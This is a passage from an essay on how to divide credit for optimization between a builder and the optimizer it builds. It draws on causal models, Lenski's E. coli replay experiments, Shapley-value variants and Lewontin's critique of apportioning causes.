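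For nested optimizers, the starting time matters too. If measurement starts tonight, the thermostat is already installed, and the engineer's work is part of the starting state. If it starts a year earlier, before the engineer has designed anything, the gain includes the effects of both the design and the thermostat's switching tonight. In either case, the measure gives one number for the whole trajectory and doesn't divide it between the engineer and the thermostat.

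### Finding an optimizer by damaging the system

Altair's other proposal is a way to locate the optimizer. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of on-or-off cells that update at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Some patterns, called glider guns, keep producing small moving patterns called gliders. If we rank boards with more gliders higher, a board with a glider gun moves up the ranking.

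We can locate the optimizer by changing some cells in the starting board, running it again, and looking for regions where a change destroys the gain. Altair suggests flipping every cell in turn and counting the gliders after 1,000 steps. After a flip, the gun would sometimes repair itself and sometimes fall apart. Altair hadn't run this calculation, but expected that most flips would either make no difference or leave almost no gliders.

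A change far from the gun can also stop it. For example, new cells in an empty area could form a pattern that flies in and destroys the gun. Altair wouldn't call the empty area part of the optimizer, even though the gun depends on that area staying empty. Flipping one cell at a time should avoid most of these cases, because a single cell is unlikely to form such a pattern.

But flipping one cell at a time can miss parts that matter only jointly. Altair's Dovetail page *Optimizer* raises the possibility of a system that still optimizes after a change to any single part, but stops after a change to any larger group of parts. Testing each part separately would miss this optimizer, and finding it would require testing groups, which would involve more asteroids.

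This test also fails to locate evolution, for a different reason. If something destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life would fill it in again. Life would also recover if almost all of it were destroyed, though that would take much longer. Altair concludes that evolution is a non-localized optimizer. A brain is much easier to locate, since damage to a small region of an animal can stop it from steering anything. The test can therefore locate the brain but not the process that built it, though that process may still deserve credit for the outcome.

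### Backups and replaceability

The likeliest-substitute baseline gives an awkward result when the substitute is better than the original. In Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan plays Go and chooses moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make a win more likely, so the removal test gives Filan negative credit, even though Filan is clearly not trying to lose.

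A commenter replied that the negative score might be right, because failing to hand over to Shin was a mistake if the goal was for Filan's side to win. The commenter accepted that this is unfair to a player who doesn't know Shin is there, and thought we would need to judge the play by the player's own beliefs.

Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, where one cause acts first and a backup stays idle. David Lewis dealt with many such cases by looking for a chain of dependence. Suppose a second engineer would have designed an equally good thermostat if the first had declined. The warm room then doesn't depend on the first engineer. But once the first thermostat is on the wall and the second engineer has gone home, tonight's warmth depends on that thermostat, which depended on the first engineer. This chain makes the first engineer a cause. Such a chain is harder to build in the Go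 game because Shin stays ready to take over until the last move.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general fix. They represent the situation with variables and equations, and test a cause by changing it while holding some other variables at chosen values. In this example, the second engineer works only if the first doesn't, and there is a thermostat if either works. If we hold the second engineer at "doesn't work", which is what actually happened, and remove the first, there is no thermostat, so the first engineer was a cause. Holding Shin out of the game shows in the same way that Filan was a cause.

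The answer depends on which values we may choose. For the animal whose fear of snakes is both inborn and learned, each source is a cause if we may switch one off while testing the other. Under a later version of Halpern's definition, we may hold variables only at their actual values, so the two sources together are the cause and each is only part of it.

This improves on simple removal for deciding *whether* something was a cause, but it doesn't settle *how much* that thing contributed. The first engineer earns the 3 bits from the "nothing" row of the table if the second is held idle, but almost none if the second is free to respond. The larger number seems better for describing who warmed the room, and the smaller one for deciding how much to pay to keep the first engineer.

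### Changing what a builder does

Another option is to keep the builder but change its behavior. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses this idea in a proposal for an AI system that would work out whom it should assist. The system looks for its *precursors*. An agent H is a precursor of an agent G if there is some policy such that, had H followed it, G's program would never have run.

By the same test, an engineer is a precursor of a thermostat because the engineer could have chosen not to build it. We don't have to imagine a world without the engineer. But the definition, like the removal test, also picks out the engineer's parents, and perhaps a courier who could have destroyed the prototype. Kosoy's proposal therefore needs more steps to sort the precursors into humans, other animals, earlier AIs and so on. To identify the user, Kosoy suggests looking for the precursor nearest to the AI,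 measured partly by how much information passes between the precursor's actions and observations and those of the AI. The definition can't give shares of credit because an agent either is a precursor or isn't.

Kosoy also noticed a technical problem that applies to other builders. If a hypothesis about the world already implies that H creates G, then supposing that H does something else contradicts the hypothesis, and the formal test breaks down. Kosoy suggests also considering less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave G's creation uncertain. The more certain it was that a builder would build, the less specific we have to make the hypothesis before we can ask what would have happened otherwise.

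DeepMind (2022) presented a related definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but an engineer who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different one. The system therefore counts as an agent under this definition only if we include the thermostat's design process.

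Natural selection doesn't choose anything, so it's less clear what a different policy would mean for it. But we can ask what selection would have produced from a different starting point, and biologists have tested this with bacteria.

### Rerunning evolution from frozen ancestors

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Their flasks contain a little glucose, which they eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to grow on citrate. By 33,000 generations, stronger citrate users had appeared and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations, according to *Contingency and determinism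 in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018).

The ability to use citrate might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that made a later one possible or useful. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting the population from 16 points in its history and letting it evolve again, thousands of times in total. If the rare-mutation explanation were right, citrate users should have been equally likely from every starting point. They appeared only in populations that started from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later.

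*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Citrate users were significantly more likely to arise from later bacteria, but were still very rare.

These replays use an earlier version as the baseline. The credit for the intervening history, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier the ability became. Even here, we can't calculate the full amount, because a search of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells found no citrate users. If the ancestor produced one per 2.8 trillion cells, we would expect to find three, and would find none only about 5% of the time. So the ancestor's rate is probably lower than that, but it could be a little lower or a million times lower. Each halving of that rate adds a bit to the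 credit for the intervening history, so a count of zero sets no upper limit on the credit.

Blount later sequenced 29 genomes and found that at least three branches of the population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to grow on citrate appeared. It arose in one branch when a duplication placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. All three branches contained bacteria that could evolve the ability, but some branches did so more readily than others, which suggests that several earlier mutations had helped.

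Some of those mutations favored the ability to use citrate, and others worked against it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that the ability would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. But early on, bacteria with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose would have outcompeted any citrate users. Adaptation to glucose then made the ability harmful. Further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria grow on acetate (a waste product of glucose use), made it slightly beneficial again. By then, mutations with large benefits had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

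The credit for this history therefore depends on which earlier version we use. Later evolution made the ability more useful than it was in the bacteria it had harmed, but compared with the ancestor, it only restored a slight benefit, and the main change was less competition. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that one of the beneficial mutations helped to keep the first citrate users from dying out, but reduced fitness once their descendants had become good at using citrate.

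Measuring fitness at a single moment can also mislead. Blount and colleagues describe a replay experiment on another of the twelve populations, in which the branch that eventually won had been less fit than its rival early on. The replays showed that it won because it was more likely to produce large improvements later. Removing each branch at that early stage and measuring the immediate loss of fitness would have given more credit to the eventual loser.

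In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each, and gave them maltose instead of glucose. The new populations differed greatly in fitness at first, but were much more alike after 1,000 generations. Earlier evolution would get little credit for their final fitness on maltose, because selection reached a similar result from different starting points.

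A replay can therefore measure how much an outcome depended on what happened between two frozen samples, but not how much of that was due to natural selection. Chance mutations and random losses also occur in that interval, and selection acts in every replay, including those that start from the ancestor. To isolate selection, researchers would also need populations that had spent the same interval under little or no selection.

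The result also depends on the conditions researchers hold fixed. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual interpretation of Lenski's experiment, because direct selection for growth on citrate can produce the ability in 12 to 100 generations. Blount and colleagues describe such selection as prolonged, intense and focused, unlike the conditions in Lenski's flasks. These findings are compatible. In flasks where glucose is the usual food, 20,000 generations of earlier evolution made a large difference to whether citrate users appeared. When an experimenter selects directly for citrate use, that selection can replace most of this history, and more of the credit goes to the experimenter for choosing the conditions.

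## Formulas that make the shares add up

The removal test counts an interaction twice, and adding levels one at a time makes the answer depend on the order. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula that avoids both problems. He wrote it for players dividing a payoff they earned together, but the formula only needs a score for every possible group, so the levels of a nested system can take the players' place.

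### Averaging over the orders

In the example of the machine settings, where the two levels score 10 bits together, the builder's structure adds 2 bits if it comes first and 9 if it comes second. The built optimizer's search adds 1 or 8. The Shapley value is each level's average over the two orders:

builder: (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 bits

built optimizer: (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 bits

Each level gets the bits it scores alone plus half of the 7-bit interaction. This method also works when the levels are redundant. The inborn and the learned fear of snakes each score 10 bits alone and 10 together, so each gets 5 bits, whereas the removal test gave both zero.

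With n levels there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the general formula is

share of level i = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of levels in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the levels in S come before i, and the second is what i adds when it joins them.

An average may look like an arbitrary compromise, but Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets certain conditions, or axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives them in their original form as three axioms. Most later writers list four:

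- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole result.
- **Null player:** a level that never changes the score of any group gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two levels that always add the same amount as each other get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each level's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

These axioms fix the answer for two levels. The 10 bits split into 2 that need only the structure, 1 that needs only the search, and 7 that need both. The search is a null player for the first piece, so the structure gets both bits. The structure is a null player for the second, so the search gets that bit. Symmetry divides the 7 bits equally, and linearity lets us add the pieces together. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reached the same result by replacing linearity and the null-player condition with a monotonicity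 condition, roughly that a player's share must not fall if what the player adds to each group stays the same or rises.

### What the axioms assume about nested levels

Efficiency assumes that the list of levels is complete. If we list only the engineer and the thermostat, they divide all the credit for the warm room, and the heater and the electricity company get none.

Assuming linearity causes no problems when we add up separate nights, because bits from independent events add. But linearity doesn't justify using bits. If we instead divide the increase in the *probability* of success, the builder's share of the total falls from 55% to 50.1%, because almost all of the increase comes from the interaction.

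Symmetry is harder to accept because it treats the levels as interchangeable except for what they add to each group, ignoring that one produced the other. The equal split of the 7 bits depends entirely on this axiom.

The formula also requires a score for every group of levels, even one that could not exist, such as a thermostat without an engineer.

Even when every group exists, the shares are only as reliable as the scores. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning alone scored 9.2 bits, selection alone appeared to score 0, and both together scored 19.8. The Shapley value then gives learning 14.5 bits and selection 5.3. If selection alone scores 17.5 bits, as Santos and colleagues' reruns imply, learning gets 5.75 and selection 14.05. Both divisions add up to 19.8, but learning gets the larger share in the first and selection gets it in the second.

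### When the built optimizer cannot exist without its builder

Economists have a way to handle groups that can't act. *Games with permission structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) studies organizations in which some players need permission from others. In its example, a seller values an object at $10, one buyer values it at $20, and a second buyer values it at $30. Together they can get at most $30 from the object, and the Shapley value gives the seller $21.67, the first buyer $1.67 and the second buyer $6.67. If the first buyer owns the object and the seller only has the right to use it, no group can earn anything without the first buyer's permission. The shares then become $13.33 each for the seller and the first buyer, and $3.33 for the second buyer.

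In general, they find the largest part of a group whose members all have their superiors with them, and give the whole group the score of that part. For nested optimizers, we can treat the builder as the built optimizer's superior. The built optimizer alone then scores 0 instead of 1, and the shares are

builder: (2 + 10)/2 = 6 bits

built optimizer: (8 + 0)/2 = 4 bits

This is a neat repair because it doesn't require anyone to imagine a thermostat without a designer. But permission isn't quite the same as construction, because an owner can still refuse to sell, while an engineer who has delivered a thermostat no longer has a veto over it.

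The repair also gives credit to everyone further up. Gilles and colleagues show that when players' outputs add, each player's output is divided equally among that player and all of its superiors. If a thermostat is worth 3 bits and we list only its engineer above it, each gets 1.5 bits. If we also list 29 of the engineer's ancestors, the thermostat has 30 superiors and keeps less than a tenth of a bit. The removal test gave every ancestor the full 3 bits. Permission structures keep the total at 3, but the thermostat's share shrinks with every ancestor we list.

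Superiors can earn a share without producing anything. In another example, two workers under four managers produce 1 unit each when working alone and 5 units in total when working together. The managers produce nothing but receive about 68% of the 5 units, and the top manager receives more than either worker.

They also mention a version in which a player needs permission from only one superior. This would suit a thermostat that either of two engineers could have designed. If both engineers are its superiors, the thermostat gets 2 of the 3 bits and each engineer gets half a bit. The engineers get equal shares even if only one of them did the work, because symmetry depends only on what each could have added.

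### Letting causal order decide

Some researchers have dropped symmetry when explaining an AI model's predictions, which they do by treating the model's inputs as players and dividing the prediction among them. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) consider two inputs that carry the same information because one fully determines the other. Symmetry requires equal shares, but we might prefer to give all the credit to the input that came first causally.

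Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow any weighting of the orders. If the builder comes first with weight p, its share in our example is 2p + 9(1 − p), which can be anything from 2 to 9 bits. Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to choose the weights. In their "distal" version, causes always come before their effects, and in their "proximate" version, effects come first. For two nested levels, each version leaves only one order:

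| Order | Builder | Built optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder first | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| Built optimizer first | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Average of both (Shapley value) | 5.5 bits | 4.5 bits |

Putting the builder first gives the whole 7-bit interaction to the built optimizer, though this is the order in which things happened, which seems a good reason to choose it. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) state as an axiom that whatever a group can achieve only jointly goes to those of its members who have nobody after them. They trace such restricted orders back to work by Faigle and Kern in 1992. They also let users assign weights that make some players likely to come later than others, but these weights can't change the result here because a chain of builder and built optimizer has only one permitted order.

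An engineer could reasonably object to this division if they left the structure incomplete on purpose, expecting the search to finish it. The structure is worth little alone only because it was designed to work with the search, and 2 bits seems too little credit for that foresight. The objection is weaker for natural selection and gradient descent, which have no foresight.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, found another problem with asymmetric shares. They consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two random binary inputs is 1. Knowing either input alone doesn't help to predict the output, but knowing both determines it. When the output is 1, the Shapley value gives each input 1/4. Declaring that the first input causally precedes the second, but with zero influence, changes nothing about the inputs or the network, yet the asymmetric shares become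 0 and 1/2. A builder with arbitrarily weak influence could therefore lose or gain a large share merely because somebody drew an arrow from it to the optimizer.

### Removing a level, setting it, and observing it

Frye and colleagues describe the distal version as favoring root causes, yet it gave our builder only 2 bits because our scores mean something different from theirs. We scored the builder's structure with the search removed, whereas they score an input with the later inputs merely unknown, so an early input gets credit for what it reveals about the later ones.

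They tested this on census data, with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but when they placed sex, age, race and native country before the other inputs, sex had the largest share, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

There are at least three ways to score a group of levels. We can take the missing levels away. We can put the chosen levels in place by intervention and let everything else follow its usual course. Or we can observe that the chosen levels are present and infer what else is probably true. Suppose that our builder always goes on to produce a searching program, that such programs almost never arise otherwise, and that such builders are very rare. The scores and Shapley values are then

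| How we score a group | Builder alone | Optimizer alone | Builder's share | Optimizer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rest away; each can exist alone | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Take the rest away; the optimizer needs its builder | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Put the group in place by intervention | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Observe that the group is present | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Putting the builder in place scores 10 because the builder then produces the search as usual, but putting the search in place by hand scores only 1 because that doesn't create a builder. *Observing* the search is different because we can then infer that a builder must have been at work. The builder-first order gives the builder all 10 bits in the last two rows, so the same order can give the builder either a fifth of the credit or all of it.

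Observation can give credit to something that has no effect, such as a maker's badge on the thermostat. If only good thermostats carry the badge, seeing it is evidence that the room will be warm, so the badge earns a share, even though sticking it on a bad thermostat would do nothing. Heskes and colleagues prefer intervention for this reason. They illustrate the differences with a model of bicycle rentals on two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both about 13 degrees. A method that ignores the link between season and temperature explains the two predictions almost identically. Their causal version also gives credit to the season, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

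Researchers still disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that dropping an input from a model should mean averaging over its ordinary distribution, not inferring it from the other inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the opposing argument that this averaging evaluates models on combinations of inputs that never occur. It says the choice of scores is often the most consequential one in such work, and that intervention in this narrower sense and observation give the same scores only when the inputs are independent. A builder and the thing it built are never independent, so the choice can't be avoided here.

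Recent work has mostly made the causal versions more usable. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) addresses the amount of computation required by the intervention version, which needs a score for each of 2ⁿ groups. *cc-Shapley* (2026) combines observation and intervention, observing the input in question and intervening on the others. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the asymmetric version to genes and allows only groups that respect the causal structure. All of these methods need causal knowledge. The software package described in *shapr* (2025), for example, requires users to supply at least a partial causal order. For nested optimizers, that order is easy to supply, since we know which level built which.

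### Crediting each stage with what it adds

None of the versions so far is designed to separate what a level adds from what it inherits and passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) separates them. If one late train delays a second, the method measures how much delay the second train added beyond what it inherited.

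One method treats each stage as a function of its inputs and a new part that arises at that stage. A stage's *intrinsic causal contribution* is how much learning its new part reduces our uncertainty about the final result. When the new parts interact, this reduction can depend on the order in which we learn them, so the method averages over all the orders, as Shapley did.

Suppose engineers working across many buildings restrict half of their thermostats to the four colder temperature bands and half to the four warmer ones. Each thermostat then chooses one of its four bands based on its own record of when people use the room, and all four are equally likely. The final setting is equally likely to be any of eight bands, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning which half the engineers chose removes 1 bit, and then learning which band the thermostat chose removes the other 2, so the engineers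 contribute 1 bit and the thermostat contributes 2.

If the engineer instead chooses the exact band and the thermostat copies it, the engineer contributes 3 bits and the thermostat 0. The intervention version of the Shapley value, applied to uncertainty, would give them 1.5 bits each, crediting the thermostat because changing its setting could change the room's temperature. Janzing and colleagues allow only changes to what a stage adds, while the stage keeps responding to its inputs as usual. Under their method, a thermostat that only copies the engineer's choice adds nothing that could be changed.

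They don't claim that this is the only correct notion of influence. In their example, three people take turns adding a section to a document. By intrinsic contribution, each person gets credit for one section. But the last writer could have corrected all three sections, the second writer two, and the first only one. Similarly, a brain that inherits a taste for sugar adds nothing to that taste, but its owner may be able to resist it, whereas a simple thermostat can't revise its set point. A notion of influence that counts possible corrections gives more credit to an optimizer that could have overridden its builder, even if it never did.

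Intrinsic contribution depends on how far back we trace the causes. If we leave the engineer out, the copying thermostat gets all 3 bits. If we discover that the engineer copied the setting from a building standard, the engineer's contribution drops to 0. Janzing and colleagues regard this as correct, because someone who doesn't know about an earlier writer will naturally credit the whole text to a later one.

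A bigger drawback for our purposes is that the method divides uncertainty about the outcome rather than success in achieving it, so the more reliably a builder and its product succeed, the less credit there is to divide. If every engineer chooses the 19-to-22 band and every thermostat reaches it, the result is certain and everyone's contribution is 0, even though each room still scores 3 bits of optimization against the original default distribution.

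### Responsibility that need not sum to one

Some researchers measure degrees of causation without trying to make them add up. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) extend Halpern and Pearl's test, which holds other variables fixed. They define k as the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given cause. The cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), and anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

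If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1. The total is 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. The Shapley value, applied to the winning voters, would give each of them 1/11 in the first and 1/6 in the second.

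An engineer and a thermostat would each have a responsibility of 1 if the room would be cold without either. The inborn and learned fears of snakes would each have 1/2. These numbers describe how close the outcome came to depending on each cause. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check whether a system can survive the failure of its parts. But the numbers don't measure how much each level achieved, since a thermostat worth 2 bits and one worth 20 can both have a responsibility of 1.

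Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which averages responsibility over the situations that an agent considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. One could calculate a degree of blame for an engineer, but not for natural selection, because it has no beliefs to average over.

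### Splitting one level into two

A Shapley value also depends on how many levels we count. Suppose that the builder is evolution, and someone decides to list mutation and selection separately. Neither produces any useful structure without the other, so the 2 bits of structure need both of them, the 1 bit of search still needs only the built optimizer, and the 7-bit interaction needs all three. Each piece divides equally among the levels that it needs:

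mutation: 2/2 + 7/3 = 3.33 bits

selection: 2/2 + 7/3 = 3.33 bits

built optimizer: 1 + 7/3 = 3.33 bits

Evolution as a whole now gets 6.67 bits instead of 5.5, and the built optimizer gets 3.33 instead of 4.5, although we have only used two words for the builder instead of one. If we split evolution into six indispensable parts, they get 8 bits between them and the built optimizer gets 2. Splitting the built optimizer instead, say into perception and planning, gives it more of the credit.

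Permission structures have the same problem. Splitting the builder into two essential parts raises its total share from 6 bits to 7.33, and the three shares become 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67 bits. Keeping the builder whole and adding an ancestor whose only contribution is creating the builder gives the same three shares, so the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

A version of this problem arises in computer science when people are paid for training data, because a contributor may gain by submitting copies. Lee and colleagues mention proposed fixes that resist copying or treat contributors in groups. The older Owen value first divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If mutation and selection form one group, they get 2.75 bits each and the built optimizer keeps its 4.5. *The Permission-Owen Value* combines groups with permission structures to divide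 liability when several groups cause harm through a series of wrongful acts.

Grouping the causes makes the shares add up, but someone has to decide that mutation and selection belong in one group and that evolution and the brain belong in separate ones. Biology has no ready-made list of groups like the separate companies that may be parties to a lawsuit.

The builder-first order avoids the problem in our example. Mutation and selection together still add 2 bits before the search is included, and the search still adds 8. Intrinsic contribution partly avoids it too. Janzing and colleagues prove that inserting a stage that only copies its input doesn't change the other contributions, but omitting a stage that adds something of its own can change them.

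### Measuring the total to be divided

All of these formulas start from scores, so they also inherit any faults in the measure of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested some informal requirements for such a measure, and a sequel made them precise. The measure should compare the default distribution with the distribution that an action produces, given a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is). The requirements were that it should

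1. change smoothly, without jumps;
2. stay the same if we multiply all utilities by a positive number;
3. stay the same if we add a constant to all utilities;
4. be zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged;
5. be higher for an action with higher expected utility;
6. be an average over outcomes, so that choosing between two actions by coin flip scores halfway between them;
7. be interesting and not weird.

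The last requirement, that the measure be "interesting", is deliberately informal. The measure should reveal something that expected utility doesn't already show, just as Shannon's measure of information reveals something that probabilities alone don't. The sequel proved that the first six requirements hold only if the measure is itself an expected utility, scaled so that the default scores zero. Any measure that meets those six therefore seems to fail the seventh. The result leaves little room for a measure that meets all seven, though it isn't a strict impossibility theorem, because "interesting" has no formal definition and the scale could depend subtly on the default.

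Yudkowsky's bits avoid this result by violating several of the requirements. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. A level could therefore earn credit in bits for lowering expected utility.

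Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed giving up the sixth requirement instead. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would achieve a result at least as good, so an action gets no extra credit for changes that serve no purpose. A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements with the example of someone who could either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. The robbery may well be harder to pull off, so it isn't obvious that robbery takes less optimization. One reply was that perhaps only *useful* optimization deserves credit.

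For nested optimizers, the most important requirement is one that the sequel left for future work: successive acts of optimization should add. If a builder changes the distribution from p₁ to p₂ and the built optimizer changes it from p₂ to p₃, we would like

score(p₁ to p₃) = score(p₁ to p₂) + score(p₂ to p₃)

The shares don't add up under Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. A builder rules out the worst four, and the optimizer it builds then always reaches the best. The first step scores 1.85 bits, because even a random draw has a positive average score, and the second scores 2. The steps total 3.85 bits, but the whole change scores only 3.

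The steps do add up if we fix one definition of success and count only how many times likelier each step makes it. The builder doubles the chance of the best outcome, which counts as 1 bit, and the built optimizer quadruples it, which counts as 2. For the machine settings, the same calculation gives the builder 2 bits and the built optimizer 8, the same as the builder-first division. We still have to specify p₂, the distribution after the builder has finished but before the built optimizer acts, and the built optimizer still gets credit for everything that the two could achieve only together.

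## Arguments that there are no shares to find

The Shapley value evenly splits credit for whatever a builder and the optimizer it built can achieve only together, while the builder-first order gives all of that credit to the optimizer. The machine settings example doesn't show which rule is correct, and perhaps neither is, because there is no correct division. Most biologists think it is meaningless to ask how much of a single plant's height comes from its genes and how much from its environment. The same could be true of dividing credit between a builder and what it built.

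### Causes whose effects do not add

The best-known statement of the biologists' view comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper that first appeared in 1974. If two workers lay the bricks of a wall, we can count how many each one laid. But suppose that one worker prepares the mortar while the other sets the bricks. Lewontin thinks it would make no sense to work out their shares of the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. For nested optimizers, the argument would go like this:

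1. A cause has a share of an outcome only if it would contribute the same amount whatever the other causes were doing.
2. Causes contribute in this way only when their effects add.
3. The effects of a builder and the optimizer it built usually don't add.
4. So a builder and the optimizer it built usually have no shares.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives a case where shares do exist. Gravity and electricity can both accelerate a particle, and we can calculate how much force each supplies. If gravity pulls with 3 units of force and electricity pulls in the same direction with 1, then three quarters of the acceleration comes from gravity, and gravity would still supply its 3 units if the particle lost its charge. Seeds and soil aren't like this, because neither produces a set fraction of the plant on its own.

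A rectangle is an even simpler example. If it measures 4 meters by 8, its area is 32 square meters, and shrinking either side to zero removes all of it. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook figure, uses rectangles to distinguish dividing one area between its sides from explaining why areas differ. It makes no sense to say that one rectangle's area comes more from its length than from its width. But if several rectangles have the same width and different lengths, the *differences* between their areas come entirely from length.

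Geneticists do the same when they estimate heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with one whose answer depends on which organisms and environments are in the population. A completely heritable trait can still change when the environment changes, which is why doctors can treat some inherited metabolic disorders. Keeping every plant at one temperature can even increase the variation in height, if the strains differ more at that temperature than they usually do.

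Suppose one engineer designed the thermostats in a hundred identical rooms, and the units differ only in how reliably they switch. All the variation in warmth then comes from the units and none from the engineer, although every room would be cold without the engineer's design. Adding rooms that use a second engineer's worse design would give engineering a share of the variation, without changing anything in the first hundred rooms.

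Variation can be divided cleanly among its causes when their effects add, because each cause then makes the same difference in every population. But biologists have often assumed, without good evidence, that effects add. Lewontin plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, and many of the lines cross, so the type that survives best at one temperature may do worse than others at another. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (2011) criticizes the common practice of concluding that effects add whenever a standard test finds no significant interaction.

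### Adding depends on the scale

The weakest part of this argument is the idea that causes either add or don't. The sides of a rectangle multiply, so their logarithms add, but the shares this gives depend on the unit of length. For the 4-by-8 rectangle measured in meters, the base-2 logarithms are 2 + 3 = 5, so the sides get two fifths and three fifths of the credit. In half meters the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, and in units of 4 meters it is 0 + 1 = 1, which gives the longer side all the credit. Choosing a unit in effect means choosing another rectangle to compare this one with.

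Bits of optimization have a more natural point of comparison, because they are measured from blind chance. Suppose a blind attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, a builder's structure multiplies that chance by 8, and the built optimizer's search multiplies it by 128. Together they multiply it by 1,024, so the attempt always succeeds. The structure contributes 3 bits and the search 7, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction and the removal test works perfectly.

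If we measure the probability of success instead, removing the structure lowers it from 1 to 0.125, and removing the search lowers it to about 0.008. Another reasonable scale is the expected number of independent tries until one succeeds, which is 1 with both levels, 8 without the structure, 128 without the search and 1,024 with neither.

| Scale | Cost of removing the builder's structure | Cost of removing the search | Sum of the costs | Whole result |
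|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of success | 0.875 | 0.992 | 1.867 | 0.999 |
| Expected tries saved | 7 | 127 | 134 | 1,023 |

The shares from the removal test add up to exactly the total when measured in bits, more than the total in probability, and less than the total in number of tries, although the machine is the same in every row. A person who gets one attempt may care about the probability, and a person who pays for each attempt may care about the number of tries.

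Even Sober's physics example depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose two equal pushes in the same direction would each alone give a stationary ball a speed of 1 meter per second. Together they give it a speed of 2, so each gets half the credit for the speed. But energy increases with the square of speed, so the ball has four times the energy it would have from one push, and taking away either push would reduce the energy by three quarters.

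*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives an example from real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Together, the two causes raised the risk by 4.4 percentage points, which is more than the sum of their separate increases (1.4 points). But they multiplied the risk by 41, which is less than the product of their separate factors (6.1 for asbestos times 8.6 for smoking, or about 53). The removal test therefore gives too much credit in percentage points (7.4 points for a 4.4-point increase) and too little in bits (5.0 bits for a 5.4-bit increase).

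Better data can't prevent this. If both causes affect the risk and don't interact on one of these scales, they must interact on the other. *A Tutorial on Interaction* concludes that the mere presence of interaction on some scale is uninteresting, since it shows only that both causes have an effect.

### Is the logarithm the right scale?

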